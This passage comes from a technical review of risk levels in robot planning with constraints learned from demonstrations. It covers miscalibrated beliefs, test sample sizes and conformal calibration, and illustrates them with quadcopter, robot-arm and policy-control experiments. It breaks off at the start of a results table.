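With one corridor, the violation rate matches the risk level exactly. With ten, the robot picks the corridor whose limit it has most overestimated. The violation rate at δ = 1% is then nine times what the user asked for, but looser risk levels produce many more extra violations. Because limits rarely lie far from 10 m, a correct posterior would pull each estimate towards that value. Choosing between corridors would then not push the violation rate above the risk level, because the posterior would already allow for overestimates.

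Selection doesn't always lead to frequent violations. *A q-Tsallis Safe Approximation for Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) chose investment portfolios using a risk threshold set on the training data, and warns that this favours portfolios that look safe on those particular data. Violations still averaged below 1% in a later, falling market. However, the test period had only 250 trading days, and for the comparison method, the variation between random seeds was larger than the average violation rate.

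A belief can also leave out the true constraint. Chou and colleagues first modeled the unknown part of a storage rack as a single box. Their robot arm planned a path around the uncertain region and hit a second obstacle on the lower shelf. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added another box and planned again. A smaller δ would not have ruled out the collision, because the original belief gave no probability to a rack with two boxes.

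## Testing the stated level against real violations

A risk level of 10% describes the planner's belief about how likely the robot is to break the constraint. Whether the robot breaks the real constraint in one run out of ten also depends on whether that belief is right and on which runs the tester counts.

### More runs at one site do not help

Because the limit in any one corridor is fixed, a thousand runs there test the belief no better than one run does. Random motion makes the outcome vary between runs, but the violation rate in that corridor still need not be close to δ. At δ = 10%, the robot stops at 7.44 m. If that stopping point varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the robot would cross the limit in 81% of runs in a corridor where the limit is at 7 m, and in 0.1% of runs in one where it is at 9 m.

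If the belief is correct, the robot crosses the limit on every pass in about ten out of 100 corridors and never in the other 90. Likewise, if each person has their own fixed distance at which a passing robot becomes unpleasant, a 10% level means that the robot bothers the same one person in ten every time it passes them.

An average violation rate can hide differences between tasks. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and counts a violation mainly when the robot uses too much force. The violation rate was 8.6% overall but ranged from 0% to 24% between tasks. The average would satisfy a 10% risk level, but someone who used the robot only for the worst task would see a violation in almost one run out of four.

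The count also depends on how the tester defines a violation. With a single limit of 50 newtons for every task, the overall violation rate in the same experiment was 45%, but expert demonstrations also exceeded that limit in 92% of the runs with a pack of butter. A separate limit for each task therefore replaced the single one. Each was the higher of 50 newtons and 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak force. This avoids counting normal handling as a violation, but it makes the test partly circular, because an expert who presses too hard also raises the robot's limit.

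Some planners report a different risk for each plan. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the usual definition of calibration for this case, which is that a robot should succeed in 80% of the trials on which it reports 80% confidence. Similarly, plans with a reported risk of 10% should violate the real constraint at one site in ten. A planner can pass this test and still underestimate the risk at one kind of site and overestimate it at another.

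### When the belief is too narrow

Suppose that the real limits average 10 m, as the robot believes, but that their standard deviation is k times the 2 m it assumes. The robot still stops at 10 − 2z metres. Measured in real standard deviations, that is only z/k short of the average limit, so the realised violation rate is:

Φ(−z / k)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below covers a different error, where the spread is right but the real limits are on average 1 m closer than the robot estimates.

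| Stated δ | Real spread 1.2 times larger | Real spread 1.5 times larger | Real spread 2 times larger | Limits 1 m closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 26% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 0.48% |

If the real spread is twice what the robot believes, the robot violates the constraint 2.6 times as often as stated at δ = 10%, 12 times as often at 1% and 61 times as often at 0.1%. The gap grows because a stricter level makes the plan depend more on the far tail of the belief, where an error in the spread has the largest relative effect. Tightening δ from 10% to 0.1% reduces the robot's progress by 3.6 m and makes violations only about four times rarer, rather than the stated 100 times.

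Passing a test at a mild risk level is therefore weak evidence that the planner will meet a strict one. If the real spread is 1.2 times what the planner assumes, a test in 100 corridors at δ = 10% should find about 14 violations instead of 10. The count varies by about 3 by chance, so the planner would probably pass. At δ = 0.1%, the same planner would cross the limit five times as often as stated.

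Overestimating the spread loses reward. If the real spread is half the robot's estimate, a stated risk level of 10% produces a real violation rate of 0.5%, and the robot stops 1.3 m earlier than it needs to.

### A check on the arithmetic

Chou and colleagues made the most precise comparison of predicted and simulated violations, using the quadrotor that carries a payload of unknown weight. Each time the quadrotor violates a constraint, it updates its belief and switches to a contingency plan. The planner calculates what share of the current belief each plan satisfies, and these shares predict how many violations a run will have:

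| Violations before the goal | Share of the belief that the plan satisfies | Predicted chance of exactly this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.10% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 54.90% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 56.33% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 73.91% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 98.00% | 1.6% |

For example, exactly one violation occurs when the first plan fails, with probability 30.9%, and the next one succeeds, with probability 54.9%. The printed formula for four violations omits the chance that the first plan fails, but the table includes it. Chou and colleagues ran 500,000 simulated trials, and the results closely matched the predictions. The predictions imply an average of 0.53 violations with a standard deviation of 0.93, and their experiment measured 0.54 and 0.94.

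But the true constraints again came from the planner's own belief. The agreement shows that the planner integrates over its belief correctly, which is difficult with seven uncertain parameters. It can't show that the belief is right, because a belief that was far too narrow would also have passed the test.

Simulating the demonstrations too would not solve the problem by itself. If a tester draws the constraint from the prior and generates demonstrations exactly as the model of the expert assumes, Bayes' rule guarantees that the posterior is calibrated on average. Only a test that breaks these assumptions, ideally with real people and real constraints, can reveal a bad belief. Chou and colleagues did use human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, for the robot arm beside the storage rack. The arm again hit the obstacle missing from its belief, then replanned and reached the goal.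 This is evidence that the method can recover, but one task can't establish a violation rate.

Another weakness of the Gaussian process planner of Chou and colleagues is that its stated risk can depend on the units of the demonstrator's cost. They describe the planner as achieving a specified safety probability exactly, but the probability is exact only as calculated under the Gaussian process. The demonstrations show which way the constraint boundary faces but not how steeply the constraint function rises across it. The method sets the steepness by fixing a multiplier at 1, so measuring the demonstrator's cost in units half as large would double the inferred slope. Chou and colleagues point out that this scaling doesn't change the shape of the boundary. But with a zero-mean prior of fixed variance, doubling every slope would lower a state's stated risk from 10% to about 0.5%.

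### What 70% confidence means

Subramanian and colleagues tested their confidence-aware method against the true constraint in five simulated robot tasks. At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate was below 30% in every task except Biased Pendulum. They treat this as confirmation that the inferred constraints are at least as strict as the true ones 70% of the time, but the violation rate for trajectories does not determine the confidence level for constraints, or vice versa.

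A 70% confidence level is consistent with very different violation rates. Suppose a developer infers a constraint for each of 100 tasks at that level, and exactly 70 of the constraints are strict enough. Noise and a soft budget might still cause violations in 10% of the runs on those 70 tasks. On the other 30, the policy might violate the true constraint in every run, which would bring the average rate to 37%. If it instead never went near the places where the inferred constraint is too lax, the average would be 7%.

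An absence of violations also doesn't show that the learned constraint is correct. In Blocked Walker, the robot must not retreat further than 3 units behind its starting point. A learned limit of 5 units is too lax, yet a policy that only walks forward never violates the true one. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced these tasks, includes a simple classifier with no confidence setting. The classifier had no violations in 100 test runs of Blocked Walker or Blocked Ant, but violated the constraint in 84% of runs in Blocked Swimmer.

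The method's calculation also doesn't fully support the claim made about the whole constraint. For each trajectory separately, the method finds a feasibility value that the true value exceeds with probability 70%. The inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one everywhere only if this holds for every trajectory at once. With ten independent trajectories, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Errors for similar trajectories are correlated, so the real probability is higher, but it can still be well below 70%. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because optimization tends to lead the policy to places where the constraint is too lax.

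It is easy to state such a claim backwards. In an example about a car that must keep a safe gap, Subramanian and colleagues describe finding a gap d such that the true minimum safe gap is at least d, 90% of the time. A car that kept a gap of d would then be too close in up to nine cases out of ten. The useful guarantee is that the true minimum is *at most* d.

Even if a low violation rate proved that a constraint was strict enough, five tasks would be too few to check a 70% level. Four successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

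Violations are hardest to avoid in Biased Pendulum. The cart receives a reward of 0.1 per step at or to the right of the centre and 1 per step once it is 0.01 units to the left, but it breaks the constraint if it goes more than 0.015 units to the left. The strip that gives full reward without a violation is therefore only 0.005 units wide. Subramanian and colleagues also add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every transition. If this noise acts directly on the cart's position, even a policy that knew the limit could not stay in the strip. Noise isn't the whole explanation, though, because VICRL still violated the constraint in 39% of runs in the noise-free version from 2022.

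VICRL's other results are a reason not to trust a posterior just because a method has one. Although the 2022 benchmark describes VICRL's policy as obeying every constraint sampled from the posterior, this seemingly cautious policy had violation rates over 100 runs of 0% in Blocked Half-Cheetah, 7% in Blocked Walker, 31% when a simulated car had to keep its distance on a motorway, and 59% in Blocked Swimmer.

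### Calibration error on 500 trajectories

Subramanian and colleagues also measured *expected calibration error*, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions are right. They simulated 250 trajectories that satisfied the true constraint and 250 that violated it, then sorted them into five equal ranges by the network's predicted feasibility. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of trajectories in each range. Their method had a lower error than VICRL in four tasks and a similar error in Biased Pendulum.

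This test uses the true constraint, so it can detect a bad belief, but it gives little guidance on whether a particular δ is safe. If the test uses five equal ranges, the top one runs from 80% to 100%, which groups trajectories with a 1% risk and a 19% risk together.

The equal mix of safe and unsafe trajectories in the test also matters. Suppose 80% of the trajectories with a certain score are feasible in this balanced test. If only a fifth of all trajectories scored in actual use are feasible, and everything else stays the same, then only 50% of the trajectories with that score will be feasible. A planner that searches for high reward may well change the mix in this way.

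A low calibration error may not be the right goal. If the network outputs the cautious feasibility value that the planner uses, this value should usually be below the true one. A perfect match would mean the method had lost its safety margin. Subramanian and colleagues say their method can't guarantee that the policy will satisfy the true constraint.

### Demonstrators who break the rule

Subramanian and colleagues note that their method, like most others, assumes that experts never make mistakes. In Scobee and Sastry's speed-limit example, observing a driver at 98 rules out a limit of 95. If the limit was 95 and the driver was breaking it, the posterior gives the true limit zero probability, and no choice of δ can correct that. The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues tolerates somewhat inefficient demonstrations but still requires all of them to be safe.

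The 2022 benchmark added random actions to the expert's behavior so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As that share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less reward while satisfying it.

Bad demonstrations can also make the inferred constraint far too strict. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) gave an earlier method 200 demonstrations, some of which crossed the true limit. The limit was at 8 units in one task and 10 in the other. The method's mean squared errors were 69.7 and 103.4, so its estimates were about 8.4 and 10.2 units from the true limits, close to where the robots started. A robot that obeyed these estimates would rarely cross the true limit, but it would hardly move.

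Their own method had errors below half a unit, but its task was easier because people had sorted its 200 demonstrations into 100 good and 100 bad ones.

Even when demonstrators are careful, the belief about a limit can be too narrow if the method treats all their demonstrations as independent. Suppose people's habitual stopping points vary from one person to the next with a standard deviation of 2 m, and each person's own stops vary around their habit by another 2 m. Sixteen demonstrations from one person then seem to locate the limit to within 0.5 m (2/√16). The real error is about 2.1 m, because averaging doesn't remove that person's habit. At a stated δ of 1%, the robot would cross the limit in 29% of cases.

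### The right family can still give the wrong limit

The robot arm's collision came from a constraint family that was too small, but choosing the right family does not guarantee a good estimate either. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to infer a limit on a robot's position. Both methods knew that the rule had the form "stay above θ", and the true θ was −3 in both tasks:

| Task | Estimate from optimality conditions | Estimate from comparing visited states |
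| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The first method is accurate in HalfCheetah but too strict in BlockedAnt, where Zhang and colleagues found that the demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. The second is too strict by 1.8 units in one task and too lax by 1 unit in the other. Both methods give single estimates without a stated uncertainty. If a team built a narrow belief around any of the three inaccurate estimates, it would assign almost no probability to the true limit. The errors also differ in direction, so adding the same safety margin everywhere would help in one task and reduce reward unnecessarily in another.

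### The constraint depends on who demonstrated it

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that inference often recovers a *backward reachable tube* instead of the rule the demonstrator had in mind. This tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves. For example, a driver who wants to avoid a tree also avoids heading towards it too fast to stop or turn in time. A safe expert never enters the tube, so the demonstrations can't be used to distinguish the tree from the states that make hitting it inevitable.

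The proof covers an idealised method that compares the states an unconstrained agent visits with those the expert visits. The unconstrained agent acts randomly enough to reach every state. If the expert also reaches every state outside the tube, the states that only the agent visits are exactly those in the tube. Real demonstrations miss some states outside the tube, and the method may mark those as unsafe too.

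Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and heading quickly, while the other had less than half as much control. They collected about 200 demonstrations from each and compared the inferred constraints with tubes they calculated numerically. The inferred constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had a larger tube for the same obstacle. For a very agile system, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments with agile robots didn't reveal the difference between them.

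A risk level that passed a test on one vehicle may therefore be wrong on another. If a clumsy vehicle provides the demonstrations and an agile one plans with the inferred constraint, the agile vehicle avoids states from which it could easily recover. It will probably violate the real rule less often than δ implies and earn less reward than it could.

Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint inferred from a very agile system need not cause a problem for a less agile vehicle, as long as that vehicle plans with its own dynamics. A planner that looks only a short distance ahead loses this protection. Suppose the demonstrator can stop from full speed within 1 m, the new robot needs 2 m, and the limit is at 10 m. The inferred constraint then allows full speed up to 9 m. If the new robot starts braking only there, it stops at 11 m and violates the limit on every run.

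### How many trials a test needs

If the real violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. A single violation raises the number considerably:

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with one violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
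| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester must choose a row and the permitted number of violations before starting. A planner with a real violation rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the team makes a change that doesn't affect the violation rate after each failure and takes the test up to five times with fresh trials, the chance of passing at least once rises to 22%.

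A safe planner can also fail the test. With a real rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it completes 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time. A test with 1,000 trials can allow up to four violations at the same confidence. This planner would pass that longer test 44% of the time, and one with a real rate of 0.1% would almost always pass it.

For an inferred constraint, an independent trial means a new case with its own true constraint and demonstrations. A team that makes 299 runs without a violation across ten corridors has ten independent cases, so it can rule out only violation rates above 26%. If all 299 runs are in one corridor, it can rule out only rates above 95%. Using the same demonstrator in every corridor causes a similar problem, because one person's habits can shift every estimate in the same direction. At one new site per day, the 2,995 cases needed to test a 0.1%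 level would take more than eight years.

Measuring the true limits can give more information from fewer sites than counting violations. A team can survey each corridor, subtract the mean of the robot's belief from the limit it finds, and divide by the belief's standard deviation. If the belief is right, the results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 corridors, the measured standard deviation has a standard error of about 7%. An error factor of 1.2 would then show up at almost three standard errors, about twice as many as in a count of violations at δ = 10%. The survey also doesn't require the robot to cross any limits. However, it can't confirm the far tail, because beliefs with the same standard deviation can give very different risks at δ = 0.1%.

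The team also needs some real runs, because a robot can violate a constraint even when its planner uses the true one. Zhang and colleagues planned paths through simulated mazes with both learned and true constraints, and measured the share of time steps spent in violation. In the Zigzag maze the rate was 9.3% with the learned constraint and 6.0% even with the true one, because the controller cut corners while following the path. In the Disk maze the rates were 8.0% and 0%, so all the violations there came from the learned constraint. Where the team knows the true constraint, it can run the planner with that as well, to distinguish violations caused by errors in the learned constraint from those that would happen anyway.

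Their measure also differs from the one that δ controls in a chance constraint on the whole plan. In 20 runs of equal length, violations in 4% of time steps could all come from one run or be spread across every run. A test of the chance constraint should measure the share of runs with at least one violation, which would be 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

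## Correcting the level from data

Suppose a robot with a stated δ of 10% crosses the real limit in 20 out of 100 corridors. A team could widen the robot's belief until the violation rate matches δ, but it would have to guess the shape of the wider belief. *Conformal calibration* avoids this guess by setting the safety margin directly from past errors.

### Ranking past errors

The team surveys N corridors and records how far the robot's best estimate overshot the real limit in each one. An error of 3 m means the limit was 3 m closer than the estimate, and a negative error means it was further away. The team then sorts the errors from smallest to largest.

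If the next corridor comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest recorded error is therefore k/(N + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. To keep violations at or below δ, the team chooses

k = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and uses the kth smallest error as the margin. A robot that always stops this far short of its estimate crosses the real limit in at most a share δ of new corridors.

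This argument assumes only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. It does not require a normal curve or a correct posterior. The assumption holds for independent draws from one population, but it fails if, for example, corridors get steadily narrower as the robot moves through a building.

Suppose the real limits vary 1.5 times as much as the robot believes, so that a stated risk of 10% is really 20%. With 25 surveyed corridors, the robot uses the second-largest error as its margin, and if its estimate is 10 m, it stops at 5.4 m on average. With 99 corridors it stops at about 6.1 m, close to the 6.2 m that a robot with the correct spread would choose. To get 6.2 m from the uncorrected planner, the user would have to enter a δ of 2.7%.

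### The certification floor

The same ranking can set an alarm. Suppose a person has labelled 25 failures, and a detector gives each one a score that is higher the safer the robot looked. If the alarm sounds for every score up to the kth smallest, it catches a new failure with probability k/26:

| Allowed miss rate | k | Guaranteed share of failures caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21 | 80.8% |
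| 10% | 24 | 92.3% |
| 5% | 25 | 96.2% |
| 1% | 26 | none, because there are only 25 failures |

No threshold based on these data can certify a miss rate below 1/26, or 3.8%. An alarm that always sounds would meet the 1% level but would be useless. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the same limit as a minimum sample size of (1 − δ)/δ for a level δ, which is 9 cases for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

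These minimums are lower than the trial counts for a plain test because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets that the team might have collected. With 25 cases and a level of 10%, the average violation rate is 7.7%, but there is a 27% chance that the team's own set produces a margin with a violation rate above 10%. A team that wants 95% confidence in its own margin needs at least 29 cases, as in the plain test.

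### Tightening the plan

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros applied the ranking to whole motion plans in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (July 2026). Their planner is given the obstacles' positions but only an approximate model of how the robot moves. For each of 100 calibration problems, they ran ten plans on the true system and recorded the largest distance between a planned position and the actual one. At a δ of 10%, the margin is the 91st smallest of these 100 distances. The method then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by that margin, and any ordinary planner can solve the new problem.

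The method was tested on 100 new problems with a simulated quadrotor whose motion included random disturbances. As the confidence level rose from 30% to 90%, the share of returned plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% to 100%. Plans made without the margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems.

At the loosest setting, δ was 70%, but the failure rate was about 20%. A robot that strays beyond the margin often hits nothing, so the method guards against many harmless deviations. Conformal calibration puts an upper bound on the violation rate, but it doesn't make the rate equal to δ.

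The loss of reward appears in the share of problems for which the planner found a plan, which fell as confidence rose because a larger margin leaves less free space. The success rates leave out the problems without a plan, so they can't be compared directly with the guarantee. If at most 10% of all problems can end in a failed run, and the planner returns plans for only half of them, up to 20% of the returned plans could fail. This didn't happen in the experiment, but a user should multiply the failure rate among returned plans by the share of problems with a plan and compare the result with δ.

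For an inferred constraint, the score could instead measure how far the real forbidden region extends into the area the robot treats as safe. Computing this score requires calibration sites where somebody has measured the real constraint, as in the corridor survey.

### Learning from flights that a person stops

A constraint is hard to measure when it exists only as a person's judgement. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated quadcopter flights and stops any that become unsafe. Each stopped flight gives one failure state, which is the quadcopter's position, orientation and velocity when the person stopped it.

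The method measures the distance from each failure to its nearest neighbour among the other failures, sorts these distances, and takes the kth smallest as a radius r. Every state within r of a recorded failure counts as suspect. The theorem says that if the N recorded failures and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, then:

Pr(the next failure lies in the suspect region) ≥ 1 − ε

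for any miss rate ε of at least 1/(N + 1). The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor measure makes the region larger and causes more false alarms.

Most conformal methods set aside some data for calibration, because a model's errors on its own training data look too small. Feldman and colleagues instead use every failure for both training and calibration. Strictly, the ranking should count the new state as a possible nearest neighbour of each old failure. Adding a state can shorten the nearest-neighbour distances but never lengthen them, so leaving it out gives a radius that is at least as large as necessary. With 25 failures, the average share of failures inside the region exceeds 1 − ε by at most 7.7 percentage points.

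Every unsafe flight ends at a failure state, so the alarm can miss the whole flight only if that last state lies outside the region. If a share β of flights fail when nobody intervenes, the share that fail without a warning is at most εβ. To keep unwarned failures at or below a target η, the user sets:

ε ≤ η / β

For example, if 52% of flights fail and the target η is 5%, ε must be at most 9.6%. δ should be compared with η because η is the share of all flights that are violations, while ε is the share of failures that are missed.

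With 25 failures and a β of 52%, the lowest target for unwarned failures the method can certify is 0.52/26, or 2%. If only 1% of flights fail, collecting 25 failures takes about 2,500 flights, but the lowest target drops to 0.04%. The lowest target is roughly one divided by the number of flights the person watches.

### The cost in false alarms

Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter flying in a room with four obstacles that its controller had no information about, and the quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. They built a warning system from 25 crashes with ε set to 20%. None of the 50 test flights crashed, because each flight stopped at the first alarm. A system that stopped every flight at takeoff would also prevent every crash, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the crash rate.

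They repeated the procedure 20 times, with 25 new crashes and 500 test flights each time, and varied ε from 1/26 to 25/26. The share of unwarned crashes stayed within εβ throughout. Lowering ε enlarges the suspect region, so fewer safe flights finish without an alarm. At the strictest level, the radius equals the largest gap between any crash and its nearest neighbour, so one isolated crash can enlarge the region around all 25.

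The shape of the curve depends on the distance measure. The best measure subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest failure. It gave fewer false alarms across the range than either distance alone. Measuring only the distance from past safe flights worked badly, because a new starting position can be far from every recorded flight and still be safe. A random forest classifier did about as well as the combined distance when it gave crashes and safe flights equal weight. But to calibrate it, Feldman and colleagues had to hold back 10 of the 25 crashes, which raised the floor from 1/26 to 1/11.

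*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows on a real robot arm how this drawback depends on what the robot can sense. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it must not spill any rice. A learned model predicts the probability of a spill, and the arm switches to a fallback plan if the prediction is above a threshold. Before calibration, a model that used only camera images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one.

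They calibrated the threshold on 50 spills, aiming to let through 12% of them. The camera-only model needed a threshold of 2%, while a model that also had a touch sensor could use 24%. Each system then faced 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: poured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration gave both systems the same violation rate, consistent with the 12% target, even though one model was far worse at predicting spills. The system with the worse model instead lost reward by not tipping bottles that were empty. With the camera alone, the arm treated full and empty bottles almost identically, and no threshold could have fixed that.

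Both methods calibrate only on violations, because the aim is to limit the share of them that goes undetected. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does the same for a planner, calibrating a learned constraint on held-out images of violations and then tightening it during planning.

### Avoiding the region creates new failures

An obvious next step is to make the robot avoid the suspect region. However, the guarantee covers failures of the original policy, and a robot that flies elsewhere can fail elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of using the region, with ε at 10% and 50 test flights for each:

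| Use of the safety data | Collisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52% |
| Return to a past safe flight when the plan enters the region | 14% |
| Avoid the region at all times | 32% |
| Penalise entering the region | 30% |
| Switch to a low-risk policy when a learned risk estimate is high | 50% |

When the controller avoided or penalised the region, the remaining crashes happened mostly at the corners of the obstacles, where the original controller had rarely crashed. The backup method changes nothing until the planned path enters the region, so the alarm remains calibrated up to that point. It then steers the robot towards the path of a recorded flight in which the robot did not crash.

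The rule εβ predicts a collision rate of 5.2% for the backup method, far below the 14% in these 50 flights. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the average rate was close to the rule's prediction. But the rule is only a heuristic here, because it assumes that a robot never crashes after the alarm sounds.

A bound shows how quickly the original guarantee can weaken. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, the miss rate is at most:

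ε + (2d − d²) × N / (N + 1)

(The theorem as printed has its inequality reversed, but the proof supports this version.) With 25 failures and ε at 5%, a distance of 0.2 raises the bound to about 40%, though the real rate can be much lower. Feldman and colleagues varied how often flights started on each side of the room, which changed the mix of obstacles the quadcopter hit. The miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test flights when the data included crashes from both sides, even in a ratio of one to three. With data from only one side, it rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common.

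For the hardware test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a realistic copy of the test room and stopped 52, for instance when the quadcopter flew through a ladder or too low over a table. With a target of 5%, the rule gave an ε of 9.6%. This calculation treats the 52% failure rate as exact, although it comes from only 100 flights. Using an upper confidence bound of about 60% instead would lower ε to 8.3%.

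The team then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The quadcopter avoided several behaviours the researcher had flagged, such as flying through the ladder. Its danger score mostly stayed below the alarm threshold but sometimes crossed it, probably because the real quadcopter doesn't move exactly like the simulated one. Even 30 acceptable flights would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, so the test shows the method works on hardware but can't confirm the 5% target.

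### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A change of policy causes fewer problems if the method accounts for it in advance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two policies, one whose violation rate is already acceptable and a new one trained for higher reward. The user sets a tolerated violation rate δ, and data from the first policy determine how far the robot may move towards the new one.

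The agent doesn't know which actions will break the constraint, but it knows how often each policy would choose each action. If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the safe policy, then each recorded use of that action should count three times in an estimate of the new policy's violations. This ratio of probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. The method limits it with a cap, so that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to:

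min(new policy's probability, cap × safe policy's probability)

At a very low cap, this gives the safe policy, and at a very high one the new policy. (The paper writes the cap as β, which has nothing to do with the failure share in the flight example.)

Raising the cap doesn't always raise the violation rate. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, and only route B ever breaks the constraint, on 20% of trips. The safe policy takes routes A, B and C on 80%, 15% and 5% of trips, and the new policy takes them on 10%, 30% and 60%:

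| Cap | Route A | Route B | Route C | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 (safe policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 12 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6% |

Tightening the cap from 12 to 2 doubles the violation rate, because it removes trips from the harmless route C before it affects route B. An earlier method, conformal risk control, assumes that tightening never makes violations worse, so its proof doesn't apply here.

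Prinster and colleagues instead begin at the lowest cap and raise it until the estimated violation rate first exceeds δ. They don't look for acceptable policies beyond that point, because choosing the most aggressive policy that looks safe would bring back the optimizer's curse.

The estimate also includes one imaginary trip that breaks the constraint and has the largest possible weight. Suppose the safe policy has made 100 trips in exactly the proportions above, with three violations on route B. Under the new policy, the largest weight is 12, for trips on route C. The imaginary trip then makes up 12 of the total weight of 112, so the estimated violation rate would be at least 10.7% even if no real trip had broken the constraint. This is the same certification floor as before, except that here it rises as the new policy differs more from the one that produced the data.

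With δ at 10%, the search in this example stops at a cap of 0.53, where the real violation rate is 7.7%. The new policy would also have met the limit, with a violation rate of 6%, but the evidence that route C is safe comes from only five recorded trips.

The guarantee has a correction term. For a constraint that is either kept or broken, the expected violation rate is at most:

δ + max(δ, 1 − δ) × s

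where s is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration observation is replaced by another. If δ is 10% and s is 5%, the bound is 14.5%. Users who quote only the first term are therefore overstating the guarantee, unless they have checked that the cap is stable. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the implementation approximates them.

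### Three experiments with a stated tolerance

The first test by Prinster and colleagues applies the same cautious search to a filter on a language model's answers to medical questions. The filter removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the tolerated rate applies to the share of remaining claims that are false. A stricter filter can raise this share. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from a third to a half. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the false share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the rival methods.

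The next experiment applies the cap itself to a learner that chooses which records to add to its training data, in tasks about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The learner favors the records it is most uncertain about, and the researchers defined an artificial constraint that puts many of those records off limits. With δ at 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error fell further than it did without any control.

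The hardest task is a search for better sequences of 32 symbols, which imitates the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposes the sequences, and without control, soon more than 80% of its proposals were infeasible. Control at a δ above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

As in the robot arena, caution helps here because a violation earns no reward. But a 60% tolerance is far looser than anyone would set for a robot near people, so the result provides little evidence of how much strict control would reduce performance.

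Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, so it doesn't establish whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation. It also requires the kinds of situation the agent faces to stay the same, because the weights correct for changes in the agent's behaviour but not for a new building or a new group of patients.

### Adjusting the level during operation

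When conditions drift, a robot can keep correcting the level as it works. *Adaptive conformal inference* keeps a working level δₜ and updates it after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success). With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.5. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the long-run miss rate settles at 10%, even if conditions change.

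The rule makes the same correction for a near miss as for a disaster. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) increase eₜ when a miss leads to a real violation, in proportion to the violation's severity. With a severity weight of 5, the worst possible violation would lower the working level by 29.5 points in the example above. If the level falls below zero, the controller uses its largest margin until enough successes raise the level again. In the long run, the violation rate is at most δ, and the average severity per step is at most δ divided by the weight.

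They compared the two rules in MountainCar, a simulated task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They designed the task score so that improving it pushes the car towards violations, and a lower score is better:

| Target δ | Violations, standard | Score, standard | Violations, cost-aware | Score, cost-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
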